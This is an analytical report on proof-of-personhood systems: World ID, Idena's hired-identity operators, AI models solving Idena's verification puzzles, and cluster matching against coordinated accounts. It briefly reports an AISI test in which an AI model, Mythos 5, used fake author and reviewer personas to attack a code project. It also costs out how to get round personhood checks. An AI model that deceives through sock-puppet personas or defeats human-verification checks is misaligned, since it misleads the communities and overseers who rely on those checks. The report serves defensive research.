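World ID can tie a message to a proof, so a site could check that Ana's phone approved the exact text of her review. But Ana may have copied the text from the seller or asked a chatbot to write it.

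The kettle with 50 honest reviews averaging 3.8 stars needed 36 false five-star reviews to reach 4.3. If the site allows one review per credential, an operator working alone can post only one and raise the average to 3.82. If the site accepts credentials from three issuers, the operator can post three and reach 3.87, which would hardly justify the effort of inventing reviewers.

The rule would not stop a seller who refunds real buyers for their reviews, provided the buyers have credentials, and it could even help that seller. If only one in ten honest reviewers has a credential, the kettle will have five honest reviews instead of 50. Four bought reviews would then be enough to raise its average rating above 4.3, instead of 36. Until most customers have credentials, the site would do better to keep accepting unverified reviews and give them less weight.

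If the site requests a separate nullifier for each product, nobody can review the same kettle twice, but the site can't tell when one person has reviewed dozens of electricians, as "Lance Smith" did. Giving each person one account for everything would let the site spot such patterns, but it would also let the site learn what each reviewer buys.

### Who uses World ID

About 17.9 million people had a World ID in April, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That was roughly three times the July 2024 figure, but only about 0.2% of the world's population. By October anyone in more than 150 countries could download the app, but people still had to visit an Orb to prove they were human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

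Most services that accept World ID make it optional. Tinder users in Japan and the United States can use it to show that a real person is behind a profile, and DocuSign has been testing it for digital signatures. A tool for concerts lets artists reserve tickets for verified people, which comes closest to a requirement.

On 18 October 2026, World ID became generally available to Zoom's business customers. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, explains that the system compares the Orb's photograph, a new selfie and the video from the call, then puts a "Human" badge on the participant's picture. This links the credential to a face at the time of the check, which an ordinary proof to a website does not do. The badge lasts 24 hours, or up to 30 days if the employer chooses, so it is weaker evidence of who is on a later call.

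Early interest from finance is hard to interpret. Bain Capital and Pantera Capital are among the initial partners for the Zoom product, but their use of World ID is not an independent endorsement, because Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm have also bought World's digital currency, WLD. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks that World launched in October, but Torpey reports that the company had named no bank as a customer.

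### Letting an agent act for a verified person

Adler and colleagues also want to let people lend their credential to an AI agent. A site would then know that a unique person stood behind the agent, and could suspend that person if the agent did harm. It could also recognise several agents as belonging to one person and count their endorsements as one.

World's AgentKit, announced in March, lets a verified person delegate a World ID to agents, according to signumgc's *Prevent Double Human*. Axios reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on ways to check that a person approved particular actions by an AI system. Approval of a single payment is much better evidence of what someone wanted than permission for an agent to act for months.

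A credential requirement would have made the attack in AISI's test much harder. Mythos 5 could not have opened an account on the project unless somebody had lent it a credential, and with only one credential, its author and reviewer personas would have shared a pseudonym. But the requirement might also have kept the stranger whose warning stopped the attack from speaking up.

The credential doesn't identify the person behind an agent, so anyone the agent cheats would need other information to sue. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that because an agent has no body to check, its uniqueness has to depend on its model, operator and declared capabilities.

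### Regulators' decisions

World used to present itself mainly as a cryptocurrency and gave WLD to people who agreed to a scan. Several regulators objected to these payments. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court ordered World in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because World had obtained consent by offering WLD. In October 2025 the Philippines' National Privacy Commission ordered the project to stop, after finding that the payments were an "undue influence" and made people's consent invalid.

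In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning because its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". World could address the Kenyan and Philippine objections by no longer paying people to be scanned, but Hong Kong's commissioner objected to the scan itself.

Spain and Portugal also halted World's data collection in March 2024. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some governments had lifted their restrictions. Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025.

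### Objections and replies

People can change a stolen password but not their irises. *The Orb's Eye*, a paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, warns that even a leak of codes derived from irises would greatly increase the risk of identity theft. Tools for Humanity replies that the Orb deletes its data after each check and that an encrypted copy stays on the user's device. The codes are also split among several organisations, so a thief who broke into one would get only useless fragments.

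World added some of these protections late. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi-party computation system* reports that the company moved to split storage and deleted its older collection of iris codes in 2024. Least Authority's *Worldcoin MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Final Audit Report*, an outside review of the first split version, found that this version did not encrypt the pieces of iris code sent in queries and that its design had no security proof. World says the current version encrypts these pieces. But if enough of the organisations colluded, they could still put the codes back together.

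Another objection concerns the issuer's power. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) complains that a company that constantly praises decentralisation has put itself at the centre of the system. A dishonest issuer could turn people away or add invented people to the list. The privacy protections would make invented people hard to find, because nobody can look up the person behind a key. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, published software and competing issuers. Competition is the best protection against exclusion, but it gives each person more credentials, and a site that accepts many issuers has to trust each of them not to invent people.

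Civil liberties groups also worry about anonymity. Supporters rightly reply that a credential reveals much less than the passport or driving licence a site might otherwise demand. But a credential doesn't stop sites from tracking people through their browsers. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers may start to dismiss anyone without a credential, and that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials.

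Exclusion may be the hardest problem to solve. Adler and colleagues suggest accepting several kinds of credential and using them for extra features instead of basic access. That would help people who have no documents or live far from an Orb, but not someone whom the Orb has wrongly matched with a stranger. IDEMIA (2025), a company that sells biometric systems, advises investigating suspected duplicates instead of automatically excluding them. World ID's privacy protections make this difficult because the search shows only that there is a match. The rejected person would have to prove that they are not the person they were matched with, without anyone being able to identify that person.

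## Idena: real people hired to hold identities for others

A personhood credential can show that its holder is a unique person, but it can't stop that person from letting somebody else use it. The best record of people doing this in large numbers comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019. Idena gave each person one account, with equal votes and roughly equal rewards in its own currency, without requiring eye scans or names. By May 2022, a small group of operators held the keys to about 6,000 accounts, almost all of which had a different real person behind them.

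### Six puzzles in two minutes

Every one to three weeks, Idena held a "validation ceremony" at the same moment worldwide. Participants had two minutes to solve six puzzles called flips. A flip shows four pictures in two orders, only one of which makes a sensible story. In an example from Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer's *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (2025), flour becomes dough and then pancakes. Participants made the flips themselves, and Idena kept them encrypted until the ceremony began so nobody could study other people's flips in advance.

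The shared timing met Douceur's requirement that identity tests be simultaneous. The scarce resource was a person's attention, since somebody busy with six flips has little time to solve six more for a second account. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) estimates from anecdotes that a few quick people could manage two accounts and very few could manage three. Idena's *Validated identities* accordingly calls the accounts "semi-unique".

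Idena also tried to prevent people from selling accounts. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake, and withdrawing the stake destroyed the identity. A seller could keep a copy of the account's private key and withdraw the stake after the sale, so a buyer had little reason to pay. A buyer also had to solve new flips every few weeks to keep the account valid.

In an early forum thread, *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?*, one participant considered an attacker who had recruited 100 of 1,000 members. The recruits would know the answers to about 10% of the flips, which would let the attacker validate only about 1% more accounts. To grow further, the attacker would have to recruit more real people, as operators did.

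### Who held the keys

Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman used blockchain records, community chats and private messages from operators. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman own some of its currency. These ties gave the researchers unusual access, but also a reason to defend the puzzles and blame the people who exploited them.

By December 2020, groups of accounts were sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. A Russian operator told Idena's team about finding more than 500 people who would attend ceremonies, or find others to attend, for payment in local currency. Some operators gave recruits a modified version of Idena's software that hid the private key. These recruits proved they were human and unique but had no control over their accounts.

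In March 2021 Idena tried to make such groups visible by letting accounts join a pool. A pool could run one computer for all its members instead of one each, but it got only one vote. Operators did register their accounts, but the savings also made large groups more profitable. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues manually examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that one outsider held the members' keys, such as accounts joining a pool or closing at the same moment, or members handing over money they had earned before joining. They found such signs in all 31. They then counted pools that had sent each other money as one enterprise, which left 23 enterprises.

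In May 2022 those 23 enterprises controlled about 40% of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. The largest three controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

The study has no record of what individual participants received. An account usually earned $2 to $14 between ceremonies, for perhaps half an hour's work. The researchers put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where two of the largest operators said they paid participants. At those wages, half an hour would cost $0.36 in Indonesia and $1.09 in Russia. Operators may have had to pay more to get people online at a fixed minute, but accounts usually earned enough to cover much more. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them or they thought it was a game.

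### What the grouping misses and overstates

The 40% leaves out 84 pools of 16 to 100 accounts, which together held 21.5% of the network. The researchers did not trace these pools' transactions, but they suspect that many worked the same way, since their members' wallets were similarly empty. An operator could also keep accounts outside any pool, where they would look independent. Two pools with the same owner would count as separate if they never exchanged money.

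On the other hand, separate operators might send each other money for ordinary reasons, so 23 may be too few. Some members may also have knowingly handed over their keys to avoid the technical work. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt this was common, because they found no advertisements for such a service and no public complaints from customers. That is weak evidence, since someone earning a dollar for half an hour's work might never complain on a cryptocurrency forum.

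The figure is therefore better evidence of control than of exploitation, but control alone is enough to make a count of endorsements misleading. One Indonesian operator claimed more than 1,400 paid accounts. If a review site had accepted Idena accounts as proof of personhood, that operator could have posted 1,400 reviews, each from an account with a different real person behind it. The reviews would have passed the uniqueness check even though they all came from one operator, and even if none of those people had seen the product.

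Idena's operators mostly wanted the rewards, and the study doesn't report that they used their accounts to endorse anything. It shows that hired identities can be gathered on this scale, but not how well they would work in a campaign of false endorsements.

### Changes to the rules

Giving each pool one vote protected Idena's elections fairly well. On 7 May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts had 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. People outside pools had 27% of the accounts and 89% of the votes.

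An operator could try to get votes back by releasing accounts from a pool. Idena's *IIP-3* withheld votes from released accounts for a time. *IIP-8* (Zen, 2022) later made it easier to change pools, while preventing released accounts from regaining their votes by forming pools of one. Ohlhaver and colleagues never saw an operator release accounts to gain votes.

To make holding many accounts less profitable, Idena began in May 2022 to tie rewards to the size of an account's stake. That July, *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022) proposed extending this to the payments for running the blockchain, which would depend on the stake raised to the power 0.9. If an operator divides a fixed stake S equally among k accounts, their combined weight is k × (S/k)^0.9, or k^0.1 × S^0.9. A hundred accounts would therefore earn about 58% more than one account with the same total stake, compared with 100 times as much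 under equal payments.

Idena made hired identities less profitable by giving up equal rewards. In midenaio's model of one period, the share of rewards going directly to pools with more than 50 accounts fell from 47% to 32%, and the share going to people running their own computers rose from 6% to 22%. But most of that gain went to people with money to lock up as a stake. Among those running their own computers, the average reward for the 419 with the smallest stakes fell from 46 coins to 44, while the average for the three with the largest rose from 49 to 3,655.

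Two of the three largest enterprises closed after this and later rule changes. The timing suggests the new rules helped, but a falling coin price could also have made hiring people unprofitable. The network had already shrunk from a peak of 15,778 accounts in April 2022 to about 11,000 in July. Passport, a service that scores how likely an account is to belong to a unique person, stopped counting Idena identities in January 2026, according to Passport's *Idena Stamp (Retired)*, which gives no reason.

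### Can AI models solve flips?

Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots did not manage to create accounts before May 2022. Plesner and colleagues later tested models from 2024 and earlier on old flips. The best single model chose the right order 77.9% of the time, a combination of 15 models 85.2%, and people 95.3%. Guessing would give 50%.

Idena requires 75% accuracy for "Verified" status and 92% over at least 24 flips for "Human" status, its highest. The combined models were accurate enough for "Verified" status. To reach 92% on exactly 24 flips, a solver needs at least 23 right. If each answer is independent of the others, the combined models have about an 11% chance of getting that many right, and a typical person has about a 69% chance.

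Today's models are probably better at solving flips, but there seems to be no published test of them. *Order Matters* (2026) tested models on a related task, restoring the order of shuffled panels in Chinese memes. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 75.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 57.8%. A four-panel meme has 24 possible orders and a flip has only two, so guessing is much less likely to succeed on the memes. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports that models succeed more than 90% of the time on some logic puzzles meant to keep programs out. Idena added visual noise to its pictures in August 2022 to confuse AI, so newer flips may be harder than those Plesner and colleagues used.

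If a model can pass, holding the ceremony everywhere at once offers little protection. A person can attend only one ceremony at a time, but an operator could run a thousand copies of the model during the same two minutes and would no longer need to hire anyone.

### Sales of World ID accounts

An iris scan is harder for software to pass, but people can sell the accounts it verifies. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a May 2023 CoinDesk report that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering verified World ID accounts, with credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. A critical article that July alleged that the price was $30 at one point. These reports do not show how many accounts were sold or what one would cost now.

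World's planned countermeasures would mostly make a one-off purchase of a credential less attractive. If the original person can return to an Orb and replace the credential, the buyer may lose it at any time. If the credential expires, the buyer needs the seller's help again. But neither measure does much against an operator who keeps paying the seller. In Idena, operators turned to hiring people after the rules made sales unattractive, and Ohlhaver and colleagues expect the same to happen elsewhere.

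A face check every time the credential is used is stricter, because the original person has to be there. World's tool for Zoom already does this. World acknowledged in its 2023 white paper that a check on the user's own phone gives no absolute assurance, because the user might tamper with the software or the camera's input. Even a perfect check only requires the person to be present, and if it takes one minute, their labour costs about 1.2 cents at the Indonesian wage above, although organising thousands of people would cost more.

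Rewards for joining make the problem worse. If an operator pays a participant $2 and the account earns $14, the operator makes $12 on each identity before using it for anything else. World's gifts of currency gave buyers a similar reason to want accounts. If a scheme paid nothing for enrolling, operators would at least have to pay participants out of their own money.

### The price of a voice

An operator who needs n voices and pays p for each credential spends n × p. An attack is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds that amount, so the price per credential that deters it is the gain divided by n.

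The $30 per credential in the table is only an illustration. The last column assumes each seller independently has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme.

| Purpose | Voices needed | Cost at $30 each | Chance that at least one seller exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals of a code change | 2 | $60 | 2% |
| Raising the kettle with 50 honest reviews from 3.8 to 4.3 stars | 36 | $1,080 | 30% |
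| The same for a kettle with 5,000 honest reviews | 3,572 | $107,160 | Almost certain |
| 20,000 comments to a regulator | 20,000 | $600,000 | Almost certain |

If the seller makes $5 on each kettle, it would take 216 extra sales to cover the cost of 36 credentials, and more than 21,000 to cover 3,572. The price would deter many sellers of established products but few sellers of new ones. In the regulator's case, the comments would cost $600,000, compared with $10,000 at the 2017 price.

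The price of two code approvals is trivial by comparison. If a backdoor is worth $1 million to an attacker, each of the two credentials would have to cost $500,000 to make the attack unprofitable. The accounts would still need enough standing in the project for their approvals to count, but a personhood credential doesn't make that standing harder to earn.

These figures assume the operator uses each credential once. Someone who used the same 36 credentials to review 100 products would pay only 30 cents per review. Sites can limit this by banning the accounts they catch, and if credentials expire often, the operator has to keep paying for new ones. The 1% estimate for the chance of exposure may also be too high, since many of Idena's participants apparently didn't know what they had handed over.

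### Giving less weight to people who act together

Idena could give a pool one vote because operators registered their pools to save money. A site that offers no such incentive has to infer which accounts belong together. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects, does this with its donors' accounts.

Gitcoin adds money from a matching fund to people's donations. Under the basic rule, known as quadratic funding, it adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the total. Sixteen donations of $1 give the project 16², or $256, of which $240 comes from the fund, while one donation of $16 gives it $16. Because the rule favors projects with many donors, an operator can gain a lot by dividing one donation among 16 accounts.

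Joel Miller, Glen Weyl and Leon Erichsen proposed a remedy in 2022. Gitcoin has used a version called cluster matching, which reduces the match when a project's donors habitually support the same projects. In a simplified form, the platform adds up the donations within each cluster before taking the square root.

| Sixteen people who each give $1 | Sum of square roots | Project receives | Share from the matching fund |
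|---|---|---|---|
| No connected donors | 16 | $256 | $240 |
| Four clusters of four | 8 | $64 | $48 |
| One cluster | 4 | $16 | $0 |

Gitcoin's own formula is more gradual, because a donor can belong partly to several clusters. Unlike a personhood check, this approach works whether a cluster consists of false accounts, hired people or friends who always agree. Ohlhaver and colleagues favour the same general approach and would give extra weight to proposals supported by people who usually disagree, though they have not tested this.

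The protection costs genuine communities money. Sixteen speakers of a small language may all support the same few projects because nobody else makes software in their language. Although each decided separately, they would lose the whole $240 in the simplified version. Conference organisers have the same difficulty telling honest specialists from reviewers who trade favours.

A patient operator can also disguise a cluster. If 16 accounts each give $1 to five unrelated projects, the disguise costs $80, much less than the $240 it protects. Hired people may not need a disguise if they already use the site for themselves. The discount also depends on accounts having acted together before, so two rented accounts that had never previously reviewed the same code would still count as two approvals.
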